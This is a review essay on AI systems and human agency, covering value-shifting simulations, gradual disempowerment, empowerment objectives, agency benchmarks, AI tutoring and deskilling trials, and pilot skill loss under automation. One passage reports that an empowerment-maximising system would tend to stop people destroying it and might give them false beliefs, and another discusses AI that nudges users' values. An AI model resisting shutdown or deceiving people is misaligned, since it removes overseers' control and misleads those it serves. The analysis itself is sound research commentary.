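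The simulations show that a person's choices can narrow even when the AI tells no lies, has no goals of its own and knows exactly what the person values. The simulations can't show how strong this effect is in real life, because Mitelut and colleagues chose the size of the nudge. They also wrote the nudge into the program, so the simulations don't test their stronger claim that AI systems will learn on their own that changing people makes people easier to satisfy.

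The researchers simulated a different remedy from their formula, a fixed limit on how far the AI could shift the value of any option. This preserved the person's choices, as they say it trivially would.

The simulated person also earned more reward with the AI than without it, and was better off by her own standards. Calling the result a harm assumes that options matter even to someone who no longer wants them. That is plausible for careers and political beliefs, where people sometimes regret what they gave up, but much less so for minor choices such as breakfast cereal.

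### When every system serves its own user

The same worry applies to whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well at present largely because both depend on people's work.

Kulveit and colleagues write that in the United States, workers receive around 60% of national income and consumers account for around 70% of spending. So companies need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need people to pay taxes and staff the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did nearly all of this work, companies and governments could do without most people and would have less reason to care what those people want. As a partial precedent, Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on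 oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

This can happen even if every AI system does what it is told, with a bank's AI serving the bank and a ministry's AI serving the ministry. Managers who replace slow human teams with fast machines have good reason to, and those who refuse may lose business to those who switch. The remedies can also create new problems. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can live without jobs, but they then rely for that income on a government that no longer needs them.

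People might not be able to stop this change even if they noticed it and had advice from their own AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies that gain from it would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. They list AI delegates that represent people's interests among the possible remedies, but say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing the whole process.

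Their argument is strongest on incentives. It is weakest in predicting how far things would go, because that depends on AI replacing people in almost every role and on governments failing to respond over many years. The precedent of the oil states is also mixed. Norway has a great deal of oil money and remains a democracy, so dependence on taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive.

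If Kulveit and colleagues are right, protecting each user's judgment would not be enough, because people might think clearly and still have no bargaining power. A term like Kʷ might also fail to capture the danger, because one company's decision to automate one office barely changes anyone's options. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want society-wide measurements, such as AI's share of national income and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make.

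At least one developer has adopted part of this aim. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the document setting out how Claude should behave requires it not to "kill or disempower" humanity. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the document during training to criticise and revise its own answers. A rule worded this way is easiest to apply to a single dramatic act, such as helping to seize a government, but the slow process that Kulveit and colleagues describe may contain no such act.

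### Making the aim something a system can learn

Researchers have begun to train AI to protect people's agency. Many use a measure called *empowerment*, which is high when a person's different actions lead reliably to different results. A prisoner in a locked cell has little empowerment but would have more with the key.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used this idea to train a programming assistant. They took one attempted solution to each of 4,138 programming problems and cut it off at a random point. A language model then estimated how predictable the following text was. They trained the assistant to write only the predictable part and stop, which leaves the next real decision to the programmer.

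Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 78% said they preferred the one that stopped early. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary one, and people accepted a larger share of them. This is some evidence against the objection that protecting agency makes a system less useful. The study was small, though, and Ellis and colleagues did not measure whether people understood their programs better or became better programmers.

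Their method also treats predictable choices as safe for the machine to make. Mitelut and colleagues fear almost the opposite, suggesting that a machine that predicts a person's choices well enough has begun to take them over. An incompetent principal's predictable choice may also be a mistake. Anyone who knew the hospital director could predict that the director would judge the month by the average waiting time, and an assistant that filled this in automatically would skip the decision that most needed thought.

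In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) go further and make human power the system's entire objective. They measure a person's power by how many different goals she could achieve and how reliably, whatever her actual goals are. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals has three bits of power, because 2³ = 8. They give extra weight to people who have little power, so the system can't easily justify taking options from the weak to help the strong.

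So far this is theory, but it predicts that the system would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying, in case the person gave the order by mistake. In one worked example, where people make a mistake 10% of the time, it asks once. Asking would protect someone who pressed the wrong button, but not the hospital director, who would confirm the order every time the system asked.

Some of the other predictions are less welcome. The system would usually let people pause it, but would tend to stop them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help for good. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this made cooperation easier. And because the system's help counts towards a person's power, someone who could do nothing without it might still score as powerful. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it may one day break down, to give it a reason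 to reduce this dependence. Protecting what people can achieve is therefore different from protecting their judgment, and may even work against it.

Helping one person can also reduce another person's control over events. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that moves boxes around a small grid. When the assistant tried to increase the user's empowerment, the bystander had less control than if the assistant had acted at random in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. When the assistant tried to work out the user's goal and help with that, this happened in 49% to 96% of layouts. The highest figure came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander, and did so when the bystander came near the user.

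Yang and colleagues then had the assistant count the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had previously lost control, this increased the bystander's empowerment in about half and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved significantly less. Grids are very different from hospitals, but the result is plausible. A user may lose little when protecting agency only requires the assistant to hold back, and more when other people want the same space or the same doctor.

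### Tests and the charge of paternalism

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 existing language models on six behaviours, using 500 invented requests for each, and another language model marked the replies. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting the user's values. When users asked for help working something out without being told the answer, the typical reply explained the method and then gave the answer anyway.

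These models are now old, but newer ones seem to have similar weaknesses. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found relatively low scores for supporting users' agency and thinking. No model passed one measure, which tested whether it intruded on the user's own planning. The test may be partly at fault, and the researchers want to check their scoring before attributing the result to the models.

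Some of these tests reward behaviour that a user could fairly call paternalistic. In one set from Sturgeon and colleagues, users say they are too stressed to make an important decision, such as whether to leave a job, and ask the model to make it for them. The model scores well if it declines. Declining is sensible if the model knows too little about the user's life to choose well. That is a reason to doubt the model's judgment rather than to protect the user's, and it will weaken as models improve.

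Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting users' values, with an average of 25%. In those tests, a user cared a great deal about something odd, such as palindromes, and had to choose between that and something conventional, such as money. Models lost marks for steering the user towards the money. The results show that a system can protect its users in most ways and still push them towards values that aren't theirs, though results from one company's models don't prove a general rule.

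Paternalism is a weak objection to limits on the system's own influence. The man who asked for news did not ask for a new fear of burglars, so he loses nothing he wanted if the assistant avoids giving him one. The objection is stronger against a system that withholds help to make people think. An adult who finds investing boring may reasonably want a machine to handle it. Withholding help needs a further justification, such as the user's request for a tutor or serious consequences for other people.

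The meaning of a good score is also unclear. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to grade some of the same replies, the graders agreed only weakly with one another. The researchers warn developers not to train models to raise these scores. A model could, for example, learn to ask a clarifying question every time without leaving anyone better able to decide.

*ComBodied Agents* (2026) suggests studying the users instead of the replies, by tracking whether people keep their skills and judgment over time, whether they make fewer attempts on their own, and how well they manage without the system. This would take much longer than marking replies, but it comes closer to measuring what the other tests indicate only indirectly.

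### The director's judgment and the patients' interests

A system that protected the hospital director's judgment would give the same warnings as an intent-aligned system, but it would also be careful about its own influence on the director. Before showing any plans, it might ask the director how long each group of patients can safely wait, and record the answers. It could then offer several plans that favour different groups, instead of a single recommendation. If the director's answers changed over the following months, the director could use the record to consider whether they changed because of changes at the hospital or only because of the system's advice.

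The system might also detect that the director had accepted its last fifty recommendations unchanged. It could point this out and suggest that a senior doctor review the next one. It is harder to decide whether the system should be able to require that review, because somebody would have to judge that the director was no longer competent to act alone.

A term like Kʷ would make the biggest difference if the director understood that halving the average wait would make the sickest patients wait longer, and ordered it anyway. The system would then have its own reason to protect those patients, because the term covers everyone the order affects.

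Even so, the term might not protect the right patients. Under the harmful plan, ninety people with minor complaints each wait 140 minutes less, which saves 12,600 minutes. Ten seriously ill people each wait 150 minutes more, which adds 1,500. A simple total of minutes would strongly favour the director's order. To reject it, the system would have to give each minute a seriously ill patient loses more than 8.4 times the weight of a minute somebody else gains.

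Most doctors would probably set that figure much higher for a suspected heart attack. But someone has to choose it before the system can use it, and the director who gave the order is a poor candidate. If the hospital's board or the system's developer sets it high enough, patients are safer, but the system will sometimes refuse the director's orders.

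## The case for systems that make their users more competent

Competence-building design tries to improve the hospital director's poor grasp of statistics, while systems that follow the director's intentions or protect the director's judgment have to work around it. On this view, users' competence can change, so a system should leave them better at choosing aims, giving instructions and noticing bad results. Its developers should judge it by what those users can do without it.

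In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) use the mentor as a model for AI assistants, because a mentor puts another person's growth ahead of immediate results. In the paper's trials with 1,222 participants, AI assistants fell short of this standard, as people who had used AI did worse once they had to work alone.

The work people produce with AI reveals little about what they have learned. Suppose two trainee accountants each prepare ten tax returns with an AI system, and all twenty are correct. One trainee could have done nine of hers alone, and the other only two. Their employer can't see this difference in the returns, but the second trainee is much less likely to notice when the system makes a mistake.

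Testing people without an AI system makes sense even when they will always have one, because they have to decide for themselves whether to believe it. They could ask a second system to check the first, but if the two disagreed, they would still have to decide which one to believe.

### Leaving part of the work to the user

The simplest technique is to give hints instead of answers. If a pupil is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20, the tutor asks what she could subtract from both sides. The pupil still has to work out the step herself, which is what she needs to practise.

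A system can also ask the user to try a problem before it helps. The user then finds out which part she can't do and has her own answer to compare with the system's. Someone who sees a complete solution first may find every step obvious and wrongly conclude that she could have produced it.

*Cognitive forcing* makes people commit to an answer or reflect before they see advice. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the user sees the information that the AI system received and makes her own prediction before she sees the system's. For example, a doctor would write down a diagnosis from a scan and then compare it with the system's. If the two differ, she has a reason to look again. In a related approach, *evaluative AI*, the system sets out the evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

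*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance. So it may help a doctor catch a mistake today, but finding out whether it also makes her better at reading scans would require testing her later without the AI system.

Offering people evidence does little if they don't look at it. In a question-answering study that Warren and colleagues discuss, people opened at least one of the linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, Warren and colleagues put the evidence one click away on the same screen, and participants overwhelmingly named it as their most useful source of information.

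Users can also practise without the system, which maintains their skills and shows whether they have lost any. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration has advised pilots to use autopilot less.

### A chatbot and a tutor in a Turkish school

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared AI hints with AI answers among nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one from the practice period.

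During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook, others had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third group had a guided tutor. The chatbot and the tutor both ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The researchers instructed the tutor to give hints without revealing the answer, and teachers supplied it with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

Pupils without AI earned about 28% of the marks during practice. Those with the chatbot scored 48% higher, and those with the tutor 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had never had AI earned about 32% of the marks. The chatbot group did 17% worse, a loss of about five marks in a hundred. The tutor group did about as well as the pupils without AI.

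Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had suffered mainly from using the chatbot as a "crutch" instead of working to understand the problem. The chatbot's mistakes appeared to be a smaller cause. When the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time, but its mistakes lowered practice scores much more clearly than exam scores.

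The tutor gave hints instead of answers and also had the correct solutions, so the trial can't show how much of its benefit came from the hints alone. The trial also gives only limited support to competence-building design. The tutor prevented the harm the chatbot did, but pupils who used it learned no more than pupils with a textbook, even though their practice scores suggested a large benefit.

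### Tutors in ordinary lessons

Other trials have found that AI tutors can raise test scores. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the 48 classrooms used Google's AI system Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%.

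Scores in these classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm to write and mark the tests, and the markers didn't know which pupils had used Gemini.

Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The results imply that a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. This is a bad sign for teaching incompetent principals, since the people who most need to learn from the system may benefit least from it.

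*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools who were behind in mathematics. Over two school years, some practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which withholds answers and asks guiding questions. The others had their usual extra lessons, some with different software. The Khan Academy pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than the others, about what earlier research would predict from the website without the tutor.

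Almost all the pupils tried the tutor, Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days she practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well Khanmigo teaches a pupil who does talk to it.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations when instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. The researchers measured learning mostly with supervised paper exams, where students couldn't use AI.

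The good results in Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities might suggest that AI helps when a teacher plans how the class will use it. Scheduled time alone is not enough, since the Tennessee pupils had a tutor in their timetabled lessons and still made little use of it. AI tutors can teach well under some conditions. *StudentBench* (2026) compared them with human tutors for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and found equivalent gains, meaning that any difference was smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation.

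### Learning at work

Most people who direct AI systems are adults whose main purpose is to finish a job rather than to learn. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers in this position. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a set of programming tools none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

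The programmers with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 and did not finish significantly faster. The largest gap was in debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. Those without AI had met more errors and had to fix them alone. Supervising an AI programmer requires this skill, so the result is more relevant to people's competence to direct AI than an algebra exam is.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four programmers who had it write the code averaged 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approaches, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

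The losses can last longer than an afternoon. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) asked 55 students to recall a line from code they had submitted. Right after the session, 85% of those who had worked without AI recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used it. When asked again later, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

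AI help can also increase what people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, some of them with AI. Those with AI scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Some students broke the rules of the first test, and those with AI were more likely to do so. Excluding the rule-breakers gives a gain between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how rule-breaking is defined.

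An essay topic may be easier to learn from AI than a programming skill, because a student who asks for an explanation gets the knowledge that will be tested, while a programmer who asks for working code gets the code without the experience of finding out why it failed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews this research and notes that both studies found better results among people who asked for explanations, but neither assigned anyone to do so.

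Wu and colleagues tried to influence how much people relied on AI by deducting points for using it. Their 124 participants had to put six objects in order using five logical clues. They worked alone first, then for twenty minutes with or without simulated AI help, and then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request for help revealed the correct place of one object but reduced the score by either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point.

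In the last round, all the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. Everyone had improved, and the evidence that those with cheap help had improved less was weak. People who spent more of their time working independently before asking for help tended to gain more skill, while the number of requests made no difference. This fits the idea that trying a problem before getting help builds skill, although the participants who kept trying may just have been more motivated.

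Some evidence comes from real workplaces. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose AI system suggested replies during customer conversations. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. When the system broke down, agents who had used it kept some of that improvement, and the less experienced ones seemed to have picked up the habits of their best colleagues. Tsipursky suggests that they learned because they could revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and try again with the next one.

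That study covers one kind of work at one firm, and breakdowns are a rough substitute for a planned test. In other research, which Shen and Tamkin cite, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but kept none of that ability once they lost access to it. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer strong only while she has it on.

Support agents see within minutes whether a reply has worked. A hospital director may wait months to learn whether a policy was good, and other changes at the hospital will make the policy's effects hard to identify. So the director has less chance to learn just by working with a good system.

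### From school mathematics to directing a superhuman system

Teachers gave the Turkish tutor the solutions, and the pupils who used it then took an exam with problems much like those they had practised. People who direct a superhuman system will face problems that nobody has practised, and sometimes no human will know the right answer. The school trials therefore provide good evidence about teaching people established ideas, but very little about teaching them to check work that is beyond any expert's ability.

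A principal doesn't need to match the system's abilities to direct it. A patient can decide whether to have an operation without knowing how to perform it, but she needs to understand the risks, ask what happens if she waits, and notice when an answer avoids her question. Much of the competence needed to direct AI is of this kind, and some of the most useful ideas are old and simple, such as the fact that an average can hide a group who are doing badly.

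Giving instructions is probably the easiest part to teach. Next time, the wedding guest whose flight landed on Saturday night will remember to say when she needs to arrive, because she can see both the mistake and its cause. Noticing bad results is harder to teach, because people don't learn from errors they never notice. A system could give users practice by showing them old cases with known errors and letting them search for the errors, although none of these trials tested that on people who direct AI.

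Choosing sound aims may be the hardest part. A system can teach the dieter with a heart condition what rapid weight loss does to his body, but it can't give him a test of whether he now wants the right things, because people disagree about what those are. Gabriel pointed out that a fully informed person can still be imprudent or cruel.

Teaching also takes time. In Sierra Leone, each hour with Google's system added about 0.016 standard deviations to what pupils learned in ordinary lessons. At that rate, a gain of one standard deviation would take about 62 hours, and nobody has shown that the rate would hold that long. The director wants results within a month, which is enough time to learn a few ideas but not to get an education in statistics. If the system also improves each year, the director will have more to understand but will learn no faster.

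Giving the director a statistician may be quicker, and a board that needs sound decisions this month should probably do that first. But the director must still know when to call the statistician and what to ask, and a director who sees nothing wrong with an average will not ask for help with it.

A more serious difficulty is that the system would be teaching the director how to judge the system's own work. If the system is wrong about what good hospital care is, a diligent director will learn the same mistake and approve the plans that follow from it. Mitelut and colleagues' worry about systems that shape people's intentions applies at least as much to teaching as to recommendations. Someone independent of the system would therefore have to choose what the director learns and set the test.

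Institutions already use tests without AI to select people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Among most users, those whose style of practice suggested reliance on AI improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among members of teams for two major competitions. The researchers think this is because qualifying for these competitions requires real skill, which selects for people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it.

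The study only observed these programmers, so other differences between the groups might explain the pattern. Even so, the pattern suggests that a hospital could test candidates before putting them in charge of a powerful system. Testing might do more good than trying to teach whoever already has the job.

### Whether people would put up with it

Schools can make pupils attend a session more easily than they can make them think during it. Although the AI tutor Khanmigo was free and available during compulsory lessons, Chalkbeat reports that pupils mostly ignored it, asked it about other things or tried to persuade it to give them the answers. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen pupil could learn a lot from Khanmigo, but "most students don't use it that way". LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme that expected pupils to do two half-hour sessions a week. They averaged about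 two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

Adults who are responsible for other people may be more willing to make the extra effort to learn, especially if it is small. The programmers who asked only about concepts lost very little time. But people are poor judges of what they are learning. Pupils who used the chatbot in Bastani and colleagues' trial did not think they had learned less than others, and those who used the tutor wrongly believed they had done better in the exam. A company that improves its system by asking users how helpful it is would therefore have little reason to prefer a tutor that teaches them.

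In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) see no obvious economic reason for AI companies to encourage people to use their products less. They found that research neglects the problem too. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, ten concerned threats to thinking and mental health, and none concerned deskilling. They want developers to train AI systems to strengthen users' memory, attention and reflection, and think this will require regulation.

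The argument about incentives is persuasive for products that compete on convenience, but some buyers want their staff to learn. Hospitals already pay to train people because mistakes are expensive, and Google includes guided teaching in its ordinary Gemini app. Companies will probably sell systems that teach as long as users can switch the teaching off. The users who most need the teaching may be the first to switch it off, unless an employer or a regulator stops them.

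Making users learn every task they hand to an AI system would also be a waste. A woman who asks an AI system to translate a menu on holiday doesn't need a language lesson. The extra effort of learning is much easier to justify when a mistake would hurt other people, when the user will make the same kind of decision many times, and when the user couldn't otherwise tell a good result from a bad one. The hospital director's order meets all three conditions.

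### Teaching the hospital director

Patients shouldn't have to wait while the director studies. The system could propose immediately starting the plan that cuts the wait for minor complaints to 150 minutes and leaves the sickest patients waiting 60 minutes. The director could learn to judge the results while the plan runs.

The system would then show the director the hundred patients and ask whether anyone could end up waiting longer if the average fell by half. If the director said no, the system would suggest working out the average for just the ten sickest patients under a plan that halves the overall figure, instead of explaining the mistake. The director would find that these patients' average wait had risen from 60 minutes to 210.

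For the unusually bad month, the system could use a different exercise. It could show the director waiting times from earlier years, stopping after each of the worst months to ask for a prediction of the next one. If waits usually fell afterwards, even when nobody had changed anything, the director would see why some improvement was likely this time too. The director could then write down, before the month is over, which figures would count as success.

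A week later, the hospital's statistician could test the director on a different subject, with the system switched off. Suppose that of every hundred patients, eighty stay for two days and twenty stay for twenty days, so the average stay is 5.6 days. A manager proposes admitting another hundred people for one night each, which would bring the average down to 3.3 days. A director who has understood averages will notice that nobody goes home any sooner, but one who has only memorised the lesson about waiting times may miss this.

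If the director fails, the board could require the statistician's approval for such orders until the director passes. If the director passes but still wants to halve the average to keep a promise to the board, more lessons in statistics won't help.

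## Does automation wear down the skill needed to direct it? Evidence from cockpits

A hospital director who learns to read waiting-time figures may lose the skill if an AI system takes over reading them. Airline pilots have been in a similar position for decades, since automatic systems do much of their work but they still have to step in when something goes wrong. Researchers can switch those systems off in a simulator and see how well pilots manage.

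In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why people who supervise automated systems might lose their skills. An engineer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything he can, which leaves them to watch the machine, take over when it fails, and do whatever else he couldn't automate. When the machine fails, something is usually wrong with the plant too, so the operators need more skill than usual but have had less practice.

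Bainbridge thought that both physical and mental skills would suffer. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. She reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained by running plants by hand, and that the next generation would never have those skills. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran one by hand sometimes arrived half an hour early to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

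Watching the machine is hard too. Even a keen observer can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. If the owners installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to tell whether a particular decision is right. Bainbridge called checking such decisions "an impossible task". She suggested that the most successful automatic systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

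### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The first test measured the pilots' hand-eye skills, meaning how well they read their instruments and handled the controls, at three levels of automation. At the highest level, the autopilot flew the aircraft. At the middle level, the pilots steered by hand but followed a *flight director*, a display that shows which way to steer, while another system controlled the engines' thrust. At the lowest level, they had neither the autopilot nor the flight director.

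As they approached the airport area, the pilots missed 4 of 48 speed targets by more than 10 knots with the autopilot, 11 with the flight director alone and 7 with neither. In the same order, they missed 1, 5 and 5 of 48 altitude targets by more than 300 feet. These differences could be due to chance. The pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets at one of the two manual levels and 2 of 32 at the other, though the paper's table and text differ on which level was worse.

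Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills were mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. This conclusion may be a little generous, since a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate loss of skill. The Flight Safety Foundation describes another study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed all five below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate, but believed they were still highly skilled.

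The second test covered navigation. Normally a computer stores the whole route and follows it. Without the computer, the pilots had to use radio beacons, keep track of their position and work out what to do next. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how the equipment worked. But four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read from the chart and said aloud. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway is not in sight, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made none of these errors. None of the 16 had been practising this kind of navigation.

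In the third test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns pilots about instrument failures, then made three instruments fail. In the last failure, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong, which could lead a pilot to fly too slowly and *stall*, meaning that the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots responded in each way.

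| Faulty instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Worked out the fault | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Pilot's heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| All airspeed indicators | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The pilots nearly always noticed that something was odd, but they often didn't check it or act in time. At least nine worked out that the altimeter was faulty and still strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times, and one did so 13 times. Seven pilots had sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings in their airline's refresher training, but they did no better than the rest.

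About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. In the first test, they spent 20.0% of the time on thoughts unrelated to the flight when the autopilot was on, 11.7% when they had only the flight director and 6.9% when they had neither. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in those errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots stop following the flight when a computer is navigating, and so lose the ability to navigate on their own. Some people may also simply be more distractible, and would have made more errors at any point in their careers.

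The study shows what these 16 pilots found difficult, but not whether automation had made them worse at it, because there was no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and nobody had given the 16 the same tests years earlier. A before-and-after comparison, like the one that found clinicians getting worse at spotting tumours, suits that question better. The test was also harsher than a real flight, because the copilot had been told not to point out problems.

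### Pilots who had stopped flying

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compared three groups of eight pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. One group was flying regularly, one had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and one had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier.

The groups differed in how long they had been away from flying, not in how much automation they had used. A pilot who stops flying loses practice at everything, including operating the autopilot. So the study can't show how automation affects skill, but it does suggest which abilities fade first without practice.

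Pilots who had been away still understood how engines and flight controls work, and remembered local details such as the terrain around Phoenix. They were worse at remembering how the automatic systems interact and where to find information on the displays. Those who had been away longest were more likely to put the automatic systems into the wrong mode. Their ability to gather information, combine it and make estimates also seemed to decline more than their ability to plan or communicate. Eleven of the pilots who had been away took a second test five months later. When air traffic control asked for a faster climb, five agreed, and three of those five got the necessary rate of climb wrong.

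Much of what faded was therefore knowledge of the automation itself. Daily use gives pilots plenty of practice with automation, so it may help maintain the skill of instructing a machine. It probably helps less with instructions people seldom give. Half of the 24 pilots made mistakes when programming a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits, and those who flew regularly did no better than the others.

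These findings are tentative. The groups were small, and the researchers relied heavily on what pilots said as they worked.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

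The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. To recover, he needed to push the nose down, but for most of the next minute he kept pulling it up. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The speed on the left-hand display had been wrong for only 29 seconds before it first became valid again.

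The copilots may never have had the skill they seem to have lost. Neither had trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable speed readings at high altitude. They had practised for stalls at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning. The crash is therefore closer to never-skilling than to deskilling in the narrow sense.

Automation still played a part. An autopilot normally flies the aircraft at cruising altitude, so pilots get little practice flying by hand there. In the previous six months, the copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. He had probably spent very little of that time flying by hand.

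The displays could have confused a well-practised crew too. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but no message identified the problem. The pilots instead saw a series of messages about its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The flight director disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes directed them to climb.

The stall warning was even more misleading. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the system rejected its measurements of the wings' angle when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the copilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to make things worse. BEA found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning in similar earlier incidents thought it was irrelevant.

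Poor coordination added to the confusion. The captain had left no specific instructions for the stormy region ahead, and he had implicitly made the less experienced copilot his deputy. The more experienced copilot noticed that they were climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend, but didn't give him a target altitude or angle. Each pilot had his own control stick and couldn't easily see how the other was using his. At one point the more experienced copilot took over the controls, and his colleague took them back almost immediately without saying so.

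BEA blamed a combination of these problems and didn't estimate how much each contributed, so the crash is weak evidence that automation wears skills down. It is better evidence for Bainbridge's point that someone who suddenly takes over lacks an up-to-date picture of what is happening. The aircraft left its safe operating range less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The captain returned about half a minute after that, and he didn't recognise the stall either.

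### Practising by hand

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift. Airlines can do something similar. The FAA's 2022 guidance allows for extensive manual flying on ordinary flights. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a non-binding bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), is more cautious. It encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights, but recommends that they first consider the weather, the traffic, and the crew's workload and experience.

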